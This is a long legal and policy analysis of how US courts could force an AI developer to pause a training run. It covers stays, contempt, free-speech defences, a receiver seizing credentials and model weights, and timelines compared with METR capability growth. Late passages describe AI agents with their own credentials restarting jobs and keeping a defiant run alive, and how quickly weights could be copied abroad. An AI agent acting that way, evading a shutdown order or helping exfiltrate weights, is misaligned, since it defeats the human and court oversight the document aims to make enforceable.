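If the appeals court refuses a stay, the company can apply to the Supreme Court justice responsible for that part of the country, who can rule alone or refer the request to all nine justices. A stay from the full Court takes five votes. The company generally has to show that four justices would probably agree to hear the case, that a majority might well reverse, and that it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay. A ruling often takes a few weeks, and the company has to obey the order while it waits unless the justice grants an administrative stay.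 If a Florida court issued the order, Acme would have to go through the state's appeals courts first.

Most companies that ask for a long stay don't get one, but it is the most valuable form of delay available. The stay that Apple won in its dispute with Epic Games helped keep the original injunction from taking effect for more than two years, which is more than four times as long as nearly all AI training runs.

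### Why a company must obey an order it considers illegal

In April 1963 a judge in Birmingham, Alabama, ordered civil rights leaders not to march without a permit. He granted the order at the city's request, without hearing the other side. Martin Luther King Jr. and others thought the order was unconstitutional and marched anyway, on Good Friday and Easter Sunday. An Alabama court sentenced them to five days in jail for criminal contempt and refused to consider whether the order was valid.

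The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four in *Walker v. Birmingham* (1967). The majority reasoned that the marchers could have asked the Alabama courts to lift the order but had not tried. Two years later the Court reversed the conviction of one of the leaders, Fred Shuttlesworth, for breaking the city's permit law during the Good Friday march, because the law was unconstitutional. A person accused of breaking a law can argue in his defense that the law is invalid, but the collateral bar rule usually prevents a person who broke a court order from making the same argument about the order.

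The collateral bar rule matters more than any other to an order that halts work, because it makes a company obey the order first and argue afterwards that the judge was wrong. Suppose Acme's Model 7 needs four more months of training and an appeal takes a year. If Acme could keep training and use that argument later in its defense, the order would be worthless, because Model 7 would be finished eight months before anyone ruled on the argument. Under the rule, Acme has to stop training first, so delay costs it money and gives its lawyers a reason to hurry.

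The rule doesn't protect an order that is "transparently invalid" or that came from a court that plainly had no authority over the case. It may also not apply if the courts stalled when someone tried to challenge the order. These exceptions would not help Acme much if a judge had heard evidence from both sides and given reasons. Doubt about jurisdiction does not excuse disobedience either. In the 1947 *United Mine Workers* case, the Supreme Court held that a judge can order people to leave things as they are while deciding whether the court has jurisdiction, and can punish those who disobey even if the court turns out to have had none.

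A larger weakness is that the rule mainly supports criminal contempt. If an appeals court throws out an injunction, civil sanctions for disobeying it are usually cancelled too. A developer that was confident about its appeal could disobey and risk a doubling daily fine, expecting to owe nothing if it won. Its officers would still risk criminal convictions, but those take a long time to obtain.

California's state courts are also more lenient, letting people disobey an order and then defend themselves by showing that it was unconstitutional or beyond the judge's power. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a plaintiff who can choose between the state and federal courts there would do better in federal court, where the rule is stricter.

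### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb

A company's best chance of defeating an order, and not just delaying it, may be to argue that it violates the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are particularly hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, known as the Pentagon Papers. The government sued, and on June 15 a judge ordered the paper to stop temporarily, which it did. The case went through a trial court, an appeals court and the Supreme Court in 15 days, and on June 30 the justices ruled six to three that the government had not justified the restraint. All nine wrote opinions, so the case has no single test. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that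 publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. A forecast that some future model might cause a catastrophe would fall far short of that standard.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the court did block publication. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had worked it out from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on March 9 and a preliminary injunction on March 26. He relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly authorized injunctions, and said the Pentagon Papers were history, whereas Morland was describing how a weapon worked. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would take away some of the magazine's freedom for a while, but wrongly allowing it might help bring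 about a nuclear war.

A plaintiff in an AI case would want the judge to make the same comparison, but no higher court ever approved it. On September 16, while an appeals court was considering the injunction, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter from a computer programmer containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine printed the article in November. Warren's injunction had delayed publication by about half a year. An order forbidding a developer to release a model's weights could likewise become useless if somebody else posted a copy.

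### Whether training or releasing a model is speech

These cases help a developer only if an order against it restrains speech. Its lawyers would probably begin by arguing that computer code is speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that kept him from publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the program's source code was speech, though the court later withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion in 2000. The lawyers could add that a chatbot produces words, that its developer chooses what it learns from and how it should answer, and that the public has a right to read the result. The Constitution also protects some of the tools of speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

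The other side would answer that programmers read source code to learn from one another, while nobody can read billions of model weights, and that a training run in a locked data center communicates nothing to anyone. Even if software is speech, courts can restrict it because of what it does. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs was speech, but still upheld an injunction against posting it. Judges do not even agree that a chatbot's words are speech. Judge Anne Conway in Florida said in 2025, in a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used the chatbot service Character.AI, that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the service's output was speech.

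For training, the second view is stronger. An order to stop a computation applies regardless of what the finished model would have output, and its purpose is to prevent physical or digital harm. A judge might not have to settle the question. When TikTok challenged a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, the Supreme Court assumed without deciding in January 2025 that free-speech rules applied, and upheld the law anyway. The Court reasoned that Congress was worried about China collecting Americans' data and that the law did not single out any opinion.

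An order against releasing a model's weights would face a harder test, because releasing them looks more like publishing. An order about what a chatbot may say, such as Florida's demand that ChatGPT stop speaking in the first person, would face the hardest test. A plaintiff who only wants training to stop should therefore ask for an order about chips and computation, not the model's output.

A free-speech objection can delay an order even if it fails. In 1977, after an Illinois court barred a neo-Nazi group from marching in Skokie, the Supreme Court held that a state restraining speech in this way must provide immediate appellate review or suspend the order. A developer could demand the same if it persuaded a court to treat training as speech.

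### Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon

If a government acts by directive or statute, there may be no court order for the company to obey, and it can sue first. Anthropic sued in March 2026. On February 27, President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply chain risk.

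Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9 and asked for a temporary restraining order (TRO). Judge Rita Lin held a conference the next day. According to her opinion, reposted online as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she treated the request as one for a preliminary injunction so that the government had time to respond, with a deadline of March 17. She heard arguments on March 24 and ruled on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued.

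The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked all three measures. It gave the government until April 6 to certify its compliance and set Anthropic's bond at $100. The Pentagon could still drop Claude and hire another supplier by ordinary means.

Lin thought the government was probably punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. If the Pentagon worried about relying on Claude, it could have stopped using it. Anthropic had also received no notice or chance to respond, and the statute behind the designation was written for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The government's lawyer conceded that Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and, when asked why Hegseth had announced it, said, "I don't know."

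The judge suspended her order for seven days so that the government could seek a stay. The government gave notice of its appeal on April 2, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). Three weeks later it asked the appeals court to pause the appeal until a related case in Washington ended, and the court agreed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

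On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and made the ban on enforcement permanent. She noted in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, which officials had written after two of the three measures. This time she refused to suspend her ruling even for a week. The government's appeal was still pending in October.

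Anthropic did worse in Washington, where it was challenging a second designation under a different statute. It asked the appeals court there for an emergency stay on March 11, and the court refused 28 days later. The court weighed the financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict," Bloomberg Government reported. When the court upheld the designation in September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to keep it from performing national security work (Huamani). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

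On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the judges will probably agree, because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

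Courts can evidently restrain the state as quickly as they restrain a company. Anthropic got its injunction against the federal government in 17 days, while Amazon needed about four months to get one against Perplexity. If a government issued a directive ordering a developer to pause, a judge could therefore suspend it within weeks. The directive would be more likely to stay in force if officials wrote down their reasons beforehand, gave the company a chance to answer, relied on a statute that covered the danger, and did not disparage the company on social media. The Washington case suggests that a national security rationale also helps a great deal.

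### xAI's suit against Minnesota

Minnesota passed a law in 2026 against "nudification," the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The law was due to take effect on August 1. Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27 and asked for an emergency order two days later. xAI argued that the law restricted protected speech, while the state called it narrowly tailored, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026).

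The court refused the emergency order on July 31. It noted that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed and had asked for the order only three days before the law took effect, which suggested "that harm is not immediate." On September 4 the court also denied a preliminary injunction, mainly for the same reason, and did not discuss whether the free-speech argument was likely to succeed. The company appealed that day, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page on AI Challenge Watch, which tracks challenges to state AI laws. In a separate case, xAI has so far failed to block a California law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).

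Delay can likewise hurt a plaintiff who sues a developer. Florida did not ask for a temporary injunction until almost four months after it sued OpenAI, so the company could argue that the state did not think the danger was urgent. Florida has a reasonable answer, since the case was stuck in federal court for much of that time and most of the incidents in its motion happened after June. A plaintiff who waited to see how a training run turned out would have a much weaker answer.

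## What a court-appointed manager would need to control an AI developer

Suppose an AI developer called Acme kept training Model 7 in defiance of a judge's order, and the judge has now put a receiver in charge of the company. The receiver has the old managers' legal authority as soon as the judge signs the appointment, but she can't log in to anything. She has working control only when her instructions actually stop the computers.

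### What to secure first

| To secure, most urgent first | What could go wrong | Who could help if Acme's managers refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator credentials | Someone locks the receiver out or erases logs | Acme's security engineers; the firm that runs its login system |
| Cloud accounts and data centers | Training continues or moves elsewhere | Cloud companies, landlords, electricity suppliers |
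| Model weights and all copies | Someone sends a copy abroad | Storage providers; partners that host Acme's models |
| Running training jobs and AI agents | Model 7 finishes; agents go on acting in Acme's name | Engineers on duty; cloud companies |
| Payroll | Staff leave | Acme's bank and payroll firm |
| The few people who know the systems | Nobody can find a hidden copy or safely restart a server | Former employees and suppliers' engineers, in part |

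The receiver needs administrator credentials first, because anyone who has them can reset other people's passwords, create accounts and delete records, undoing whatever else the receiver does. The receiver also has to replace the phone numbers used to recover accounts and the digital keys that programs use to log in to one another, or a former manager could use them to get back in. An executive who fears prosecution may refuse to reveal a memorized password, citing the right against self-incrimination. Finding another administrator is usually faster than arguing over that claim.

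Weights are easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A connection carrying 10 gigabits per second could send it abroad in about 27 minutes. Some developers slow such transfers. Anthropic said in 2025 that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and a receiver should leave such limits in place. She also has to find the checkpoints, the backups and the copies that business partners use to serve customers.

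Stopping one program may not stop a training run, because the software that manages large clusters often restarts failed jobs automatically. AI agents cause a similar problem if they have their own credentials and permission to start jobs, so the receiver has to cancel those permissions as well as the jobs. If Model 7 is a few hours from completion, she should call the cloud company first, regardless of the order in the table.

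Payroll is less urgent, but a freeze on Acme's accounts could accidentally stop salaries, so the order should exempt salary payments. AI researchers also receive much of their pay in shares, and a receiver can't promise that the shares will keep their value.

### Orders to cloud companies and other outsiders

Rule 65(d)(2) binds outsiders only if they know about an injunction, so on the day the judge signs it, the plaintiff should send a copy to every company that rents computers or buildings to Acme. A cloud company that has read it will be reluctant to keep running Model 7. But the rule mainly stops outsiders from helping Acme, and it doesn't clearly require them to do anything for the receiver.

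The All Writs Act of 1789 can fill that gap by letting federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of" their jurisdiction. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), a judge let the FBI record the numbers dialed from two telephones in a gambling investigation and ordered the telephone company to help. The company refused to lease the FBI the lines it needed. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the company, although the company had done nothing wrong. The majority reasoned that the company was closely connected to the matter, that helping would take little effort and the government would pay for it, and that the FBI had no other practical way to do the job.

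That reasoning fits a cloud company that hosts a forbidden training run well, because the company is at least as close to the violation as the telephone company was and already knows how to suspend a customer's account. A judge would have more trouble ordering it to write software that searches its storage for disguised copies of Acme's weights. In 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped its demand after finding someone else to open the phone. The Act applies only to federal courts, but Florida's constitution gives the state's circuit courts a similar power.

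Under Rule 70, a court could appoint someone to sign paperwork that Acme's managers refused to sign, such as a form transferring a cloud account. But the rule applies only after a judgment, so the receiver will usually have to rely on the order that appointed her.

Cloud companies matter because they can stop a computation without the developer's help. They control the machines, the network and the power, often in several countries from one office. But they may not be able to tell which of Acme's jobs is Model 7, and switching everything off would also cut off Acme's customers, so the order should list the accounts and machines involved. They may also be unable to read weights that Acme has encrypted, so they could stop the run and still not know what they are storing.

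Some cloud providers have a stake in the outcome. Microsoft owns nearly a quarter of OpenAI's business. Its lawyers would probably contest a broad order, but it is unlikely to defy a judge openly because it has so much other business to protect. If a developer owns its data centers, the receiver has no cloud company to call, and a developer that generates its own electricity, as xAI does in Mississippi, may not depend on a utility either. The receiver then needs marshals to get her into the building and an engineer to tell her what to switch off.

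### FTX's first night

On the evening of November 11, 2022, less than a day after John Ray took over FTX, employees watched on a public website as cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars left the company, according to a *Wired* account quoted by Krebs on Security (2024). The transfers continued into the next day. Ray's team later raised its figure for the theft from at least $372 million to about $432 million. Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimated $477 million.

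Whoever has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can move the money in it. TechTarget's *FTX bankruptcy filing highlights security failures* describes what Ray's team found about FTX's security. Many keys were in a password service on Amazon's cloud. Numerous employees had access to it, and any of them could use certain keys to send money out on their own. FTX's hedge fund, Alameda, kept keys in unencrypted files. More than a dozen people could get into the exchange's central wallets, and almost all the cryptocurrency was in wallets connected to the internet. FTX had no dedicated security staff.

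Ray's team could not secure all of this in a day, so while the theft was happening it moved what it could still reach into new offline wallets. Within hours of the bankruptcy filing, FTX hired BitGo, a company that stores cryptocurrency, to hold it offline in South Dakota (Fortune (2022)). Ray told Congress that the amount secured had grown from $740 million in the first days to more than $1 billion by mid-December (Ray (2022), *Testimony of Mr. John J. Ray III*). But six days after taking over, Ray still couldn't list FTX's 50 largest creditors, because somebody was trying to break into the systems that held customer records and his advisers thought opening them might expose the data. FTX's founders had also failed to identify other wallets that he believed existed.

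In January 2024, federal prosecutors charged three Americans over the theft. They allege that the group used a fake ID in an AT&T store to take over a customer's phone number and receive login codes sent to it. The indictment calls the company "Victim 1," but BNN Bloomberg (2024) identifies it as FTX. The charges surprised some specialists because the stolen money had passed through channels linked to Russian criminals.

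The old managers had kept some access too. Sam Bankman-Fried resigned on November 11. The next day, the Bahamian securities regulator, acting under a court order there, directed the transfer of the assets of FTX's local subsidiary to its own wallet (Securities Commission of The Bahamas (2022)). It valued them at more than $3.5 billion. According to Cyprus Mail's *Bahamas regulator holds FTX assets pending delivery to customers, creditors* (2022), Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Gary Wang lost access to those assets only when the transfer was complete.

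A large AI developer should have much better security than FTX, so an outsider with a fake ID is less likely to succeed. Acme's receiver has more to fear from insiders who already have access and think the judge is wrong. She might also not notice a theft, because copying the weights leaves the original in place, whereas FTX's staff could see money leaving on a public ledger.

### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

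Having the passwords to OpenAI's systems would not have secured its executives' cooperation with the board. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman quit in protest. The interim chief executive, Mira Murati, moved to rehire Altman, and the board soon replaced her too (Fortune (2023)).

Microsoft then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and 738 of the 770 signed a letter saying they would leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned, according to ITPro's *Sam Altman makes triumphant return to OpenAI after days of chaos*. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped remove Altman and had written a memo accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying." Sutskever testified in 2026 that he changed sides to try to save the company from destruction (Fortune, 2026). Altman returned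 within five days of his dismissal.

The board had acted lawfully. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board and concluded that the old board had "acted within its broad discretion," according to OpenAI. That finding is fairly credible because it favored the old board even though the directors who commissioned the review supported Altman. WilmerHale also found that the old board had not warned key stakeholders and had not expected to destabilize the company.

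The threat to leave was credible because the staff had somewhere to go. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he feared a mass departure and wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees" (California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*). Courthouse News reported that he had also tried to hire Altman and Brockman and to keep them from joining Google or Musk's xAI. Money probably mattered as well as loyalty, because many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

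The employees' letter threatening to leave was enough to bring Altman back, though nobody knows how many would really have left. In his message on returning, in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

### Whether a court's backing would make the difference

A receiver would have legal powers that OpenAI's board lacked. Employees who deleted logs, hid passwords or kept Model 7 running after reading the court's order would risk jail for contempt. The receiver would also control Acme's right to sue anyone who took its secrets. In extraordinary cases, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a judge order the seizure of stolen files without warning. OpenAI's board could not have relied much on trade secrets against Microsoft in 2023, because Microsoft already had broad rights to use OpenAI's technology. Most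 rivals have no such license.

These powers would probably deter most sabotage, but they would not make anyone come to work. American courts don't order people to stay in a job, and California refuses to enforce almost all agreements not to join a competitor. Under the 2016 act, a judge can't bar someone from a new job merely because of what that person knows. If 738 employees left their laptops behind and joined a rival the next morning, the receiver could do little about it.

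How badly losing staff would hurt the receiver depends on her task. OpenAI's board wanted a successful company under a new chief executive, which was impossible without the staff. A receiver whose only job is to pause Model 7 could lose most of the researchers and still succeed, as long as she kept enough people to guard the weights and keep the run from restarting. The researchers could try to build something similar elsewhere, and the order against Acme generally wouldn't bind them unless they were still working with Acme or the new company was Acme under another name.

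### What a court cannot undo

If somebody has copied Model 7 to a server abroad, a judge can order everyone within the court's reach to delete their copies and swear that they have done so. The order won't stop someone who stays abroad and ignores it, much as Nexperia's Chinese operations ignored the managers in the Netherlands. Authorities seem to have recovered some of the cryptocurrency stolen from FTX, which put it back in the company's hands, but a thief who returns a set of weights can keep a copy.

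A plaintiff should ask for an order against moving the weights well before asking for a receiver. During the litigation over a receiver, Acme's managers will learn that they may lose access, and a manager who intends to take a copy will do it then.

Departing staff take knowledge that may not be written down, such as which checkpoints are faulty or what alarming behavior an unfinished model showed in tests. With the judge's approval, the receiver can offer bonuses to staff who stay, and she can ask those who leave for a written handover. She can also read Acme's legal files, which may reveal where the copies were if the old managers told their lawyers. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee controls a company's right to keep its communications with its lawyers confidential, and receivers often get the same control.

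### Who could advise the receiver

Professional receivers are mostly lawyers and accountants. They know how to take over a bank account, but few could tell whether a model is safe to release. Ray was in a similar position at FTX, so he replaced the heads of finance, personnel and information technology with people who had worked on other large corporate failures, and hired a firm that traces cryptocurrency.

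Insolvency lawyers have only begun to consider who would be on the equivalent team for AI. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, argues that bankruptcy lawyers will need technical experts from the start. Its main example is Builder.ai, a bankrupt company whose supposed AI may have been programmers doing the work by hand, so even finding out what the company owned took technical skill. The paper deliberately excludes companies that both develop a model and provide it to customers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

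A receiver with good engineers could carry out a pause, because the judge's order already sets out most of the steps. Cutting the power would be cruder but would usually lose only the work done since the last checkpoint. Running the laboratory is much harder. The receiver would have to decide which experiments are too dangerous, how to respond when a model misbehaves, and whether a new model is ready for the public. She could ruin the business by being too cautious, but if she relied on the old research managers, she might approve what the judge appointed her to prevent.

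Acme's own safety researchers would know the most, though many would own shares in the company. Former employees might be more candid, and the receiver could release them from their confidentiality agreements. Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, could examine Model 7, as could the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Engineers from a rival developer would have the right skills, but a judge should keep them away from Acme's secrets. The judge could also appoint two people, a professional receiver for the business and an engineer with authority over the computers, and say in the order who decides when they disagree.

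## How long each step takes, and what that means for an AI developer

A court can remove a chief executive on the day it is asked to, or take a year and a half to decide on new management. The table lists cases by the number of days between the request for an order and the court's ruling on it. The last column gives the time from the ruling until the company complied, or the nearest available figure.

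| Case | What the court had to decide | Days from request to ruling | Days from ruling to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexperia | Suspend the chief executive | 0 | 0 in Europe; Chinese units still resisting after 400 |
| American Tax Service | Appoint a receiver | 1 | 3 |
| xAI v. Minnesota | Block a state law at once | 2 (refused) | – |
| Goliath Ventures | Appoint a receiver | 4 | Over 16 to get the company's records |
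| Flipcause | Appoint a chapter 11 trustee | 8 | 9 |
| Anthropic v. Department of War, California | Suspend the government's ban | 17 | 11 (deadline to certify compliance) |
| Twitter | Fine the company for withholding data | About 21, from the warrant | 3 |
| Uncle Nearest | Appoint a receiver | 25 | Chief executive still resisting after 207 |
| Anthropic v. Department of War, Washington | Pause a second designation | 28 (refused) | – |
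| Florida v. OpenAI | Restrict new models and ChatGPT | No reported ruling after 68 | – |
| Musk v. OpenAI | Stop the restructuring | 95 (refused) | – |
| Amazon v. Perplexity | Keep shopping agents out of accounts | About 120 | At least 7 (grace period) |
| Epic v. Apple | Allow links to other payment options | 393, after a trial | Apple in contempt after 1,328 |
| TransPerfect | Appoint a custodian to sell the company | About 450 | 994, until the last appeal over the sale |
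| Music publishers v. Anthropic | Stop training on song lyrics | About 490 (refused) | – |
| Rikers Island | Appoint an outside manager | About 540 | About 250 to choose the manager |
| Yonkers | Fine the city until it passed a housing law | – | 39 after the deadline |
| X in Brazil | Make X name a legal representative | – | 24 |

Judges replaced a company's management within ten days when the plaintiff had strong evidence of fraud before suing, or when people inside the company helped. None of the plaintiffs in the table has persuaded a court to stop an AI developer from training a model. The fast cases therefore show how quickly a court can act once it is convinced, but they are little help in estimating how long it would take to convince one that a training run is unlawful.

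### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

The fastest recent shutdown of an AI model followed a government letter, with no court involved. Anthropic received the letter, about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most advanced models, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, 2026. The letter required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

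Anthropic turned off both models for all its customers, including Americans, and said it had to do so to be sure of complying. It probably had no quick way to check each user's nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they needed such checks.

The programmer Simon Willison recorded the shutdown with a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute, which he describes in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). The model answered just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time, and the next attempt, at 9:59, failed. That was 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them.

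Anthropic obeyed an order it thought was wrong. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak," a way around a model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method was to ask Fable 5 to read particular software and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

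Anthropic also had legal arguments against the order, which required US approval before foreign nationals could use the models. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), export control laws had never been used this way, and it was unclear whether they let the government decide who may use an AI system. Just Security called the order's breadth unprecedented. But a lawsuit might not have helped much. If Anthropic had sued that night and a judge had taken 17 days, as in its March case against the Pentagon, the ruling would have come on June 29, one day before the government lifted the controls.

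The shutdown shows how fast a cooperative company can cut off its customers. It is weak evidence about a company that refuses to comply, because the government never had to enforce the directive. The directive covered access to two finished models and did not forbid Anthropic to develop new ones. It may have slowed some research, since foreign employees could not use the company's best models, but the company could continue training on the same chips that evening.

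### Three timelines for a US court

Suppose a plaintiff asks a US court to make the imaginary developer Acme pause Model 7, which needs four more months of training. Suppose also that the plaintiff has its evidence ready and the judge accepts that it has a good legal claim. In reality, convincing the judge of that would be the hardest part. The table below gives a range for each stage. "Estimate" marks a figure based on judgment rather than on a particular case.

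| Stage | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Judge issues an emergency order | 1–4 | American Tax Service; Goliath |
| Judge issues a preliminary injunction | 17–120 | Anthropic in California; Amazon v. Perplexity |
| Willing developer pauses the run | 0–2 | Estimate |
| Parties fight over which court should hear the case | 0–101 | Florida v. OpenAI, from complaint to remand |
| Judge delays the order's effect | 0–7 | Amazon v. Perplexity; Anthropic in California |
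| Appeals court suspends the order while considering a longer stay | 0–28 | Upper figure from Anthropic in Washington, as an estimate |
| Plaintiff discovers disobedience and files a contempt motion | 1–7 | Estimate |
| Judge finds contempt | 3–21 | Estimate, assuming a precise order and clear logs |
| Fines or jail work, or the judge gives up on them | 3–39 | Twitter; Yonkers |
| Judge appoints a receiver | 1–25 | American Tax Service; Uncle Nearest |
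| Receiver stops the computers | 1–14 | Estimate |

If Acme complies, the run stops 1 to 6 days after the plaintiff asks for an emergency order. If the judge refuses an emergency order but later grants a preliminary injunction, the run stops after 17 to 122 days. At the slow end of that range, Acme finishes Model 7 before the injunction is granted, without having disobeyed any order. A plaintiff worried about a particular run therefore needs the emergency order much more than a favorable verdict later.

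A developer that litigates every step but obeys court orders would also have to pause within 1 to 6 days of an emergency request, if the judge granted it. Moving the case to federal court would not lift the order immediately. But an emergency order issued without notice lasts 14 days, or up to 28 with an extension, so the plaintiff would have to win a preliminary injunction before the order expired to keep the pause in place.

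Without an emergency order, Acme could keep training while its lawyers argued. A dispute over the proper court, a slow injunction ruling, a grace period and a temporary suspension on appeal could together take 256 days, and Acme might need another two days to pause. The range for a developer that litigates is therefore 17 to 258 days. The upper figure is more than twice as long as Model 7 needs, but it is an estimate, because no single company in the table obtained all of these delays.

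If an appeals court stayed an order for the whole appeal, the order would almost certainly be useless against Model 7. Even Anthropic's fast appeal in Washington took 200 days from petition to ruling. The judges called its questions "novel and difficult" and sped up the written arguments, according to the law firm Jones Walker. They scheduled the hearing for May 19 (Lee and Ramsden, 2026, *Pentagon Developments Add to the Record Before the D.C. Circuit*). Apple's injunction remained on hold for more than two years.

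If Acme defies an emergency order, the stages take a total of 10 to 110 days before a receiver stops the run. If the first order is a preliminary injunction, the range is 26 to 226 days. The lower figures are unlikely because they assume that everything goes well for the plaintiff and that the judge quickly abandons fines. The process could also take longer than the upper figures, which leave out successful appeals and a dispute about what the order means. Either could add years.

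If Acme rents its computers, the plaintiff may be able to skip most of these stages, because a cloud company that receives the order might suspend the run within a week. The total would then be about 2 to 11 days, which is also an estimate. A developer that owns its chips, buildings and power plant can defy an order much more easily.

### How far AI moves in the meantime

The evaluator METR measures AI progress by a "time horizon." *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with 50 percent success. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with a METR researcher. This means the model succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person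 that long, though the model itself may have taken a different amount of time.

In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. If that pace continues for *d* days, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/110):

| Delay | Days | Growth in time horizon |
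|---|---|---|
| Longest emergency order without notice or extension | 14 | 9 percent |
| Anthropic's wait for an injunction in California | 17 | 11 percent |
| Florida's complaint to its injunction motion | 119 | 2.1 times |
| Anthropic's appeal in Washington | 200 | 3.5 times |
| Slowest estimate for a developer that litigates | 258 | 5.1 times |

By this measure, courts are fast enough when they act on an emergency request but much too slow on their ordinary schedule. Florida's first description of the danger went out of date during the 119 days, before any judge had considered an injunction.

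The growth figures describe the industry's best models over time, so they don't mean that Acme's unfinished model gets 9 percent better if a court takes two weeks to act. Acme's gain depends on how far along its training run is. Two weeks might produce little of value near the start of the run but might produce the finished model near the end. A court order against Acme alone also doesn't stop its rivals, so the industry's horizon could keep growing while Acme is paused.

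The measure also covers a narrow set of abilities, since the tasks are mostly software work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points this out in criticizing people who use the results to predict the replacement of office workers in general. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports a similar limitation in other measures, where the speedup was concentrated in programming and mathematics, fields in which a computer can easily check the answer. A longer time horizon does not get a company more electricity or a stay from an appeals court, or keep its chief executive out of jail.

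AI could still make defiance easier by reducing the number of engineers who must risk contempt to keep a training run going. If AI agents could monitor the run, repair its software and restart it after failures, a handful of loyal employees might be enough. But those employees would need somebody to replace broken hardware and supply power, and a judge could jail the people who instructed the agents. METR's results are relevant because maintaining a training run is largely software work, but we can't infer from a time horizon how many engineers a particular company could do without.

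Plaintiffs can use AI too, for example to search a developer's logs or draft a contempt motion overnight. Other parts of a case are harder to speed up, because a defendant needs notice and time to answer, witnesses have to appear, and judges have other cases. If AI shortens technical work but not these steps, the developer can do more during each legal delay.

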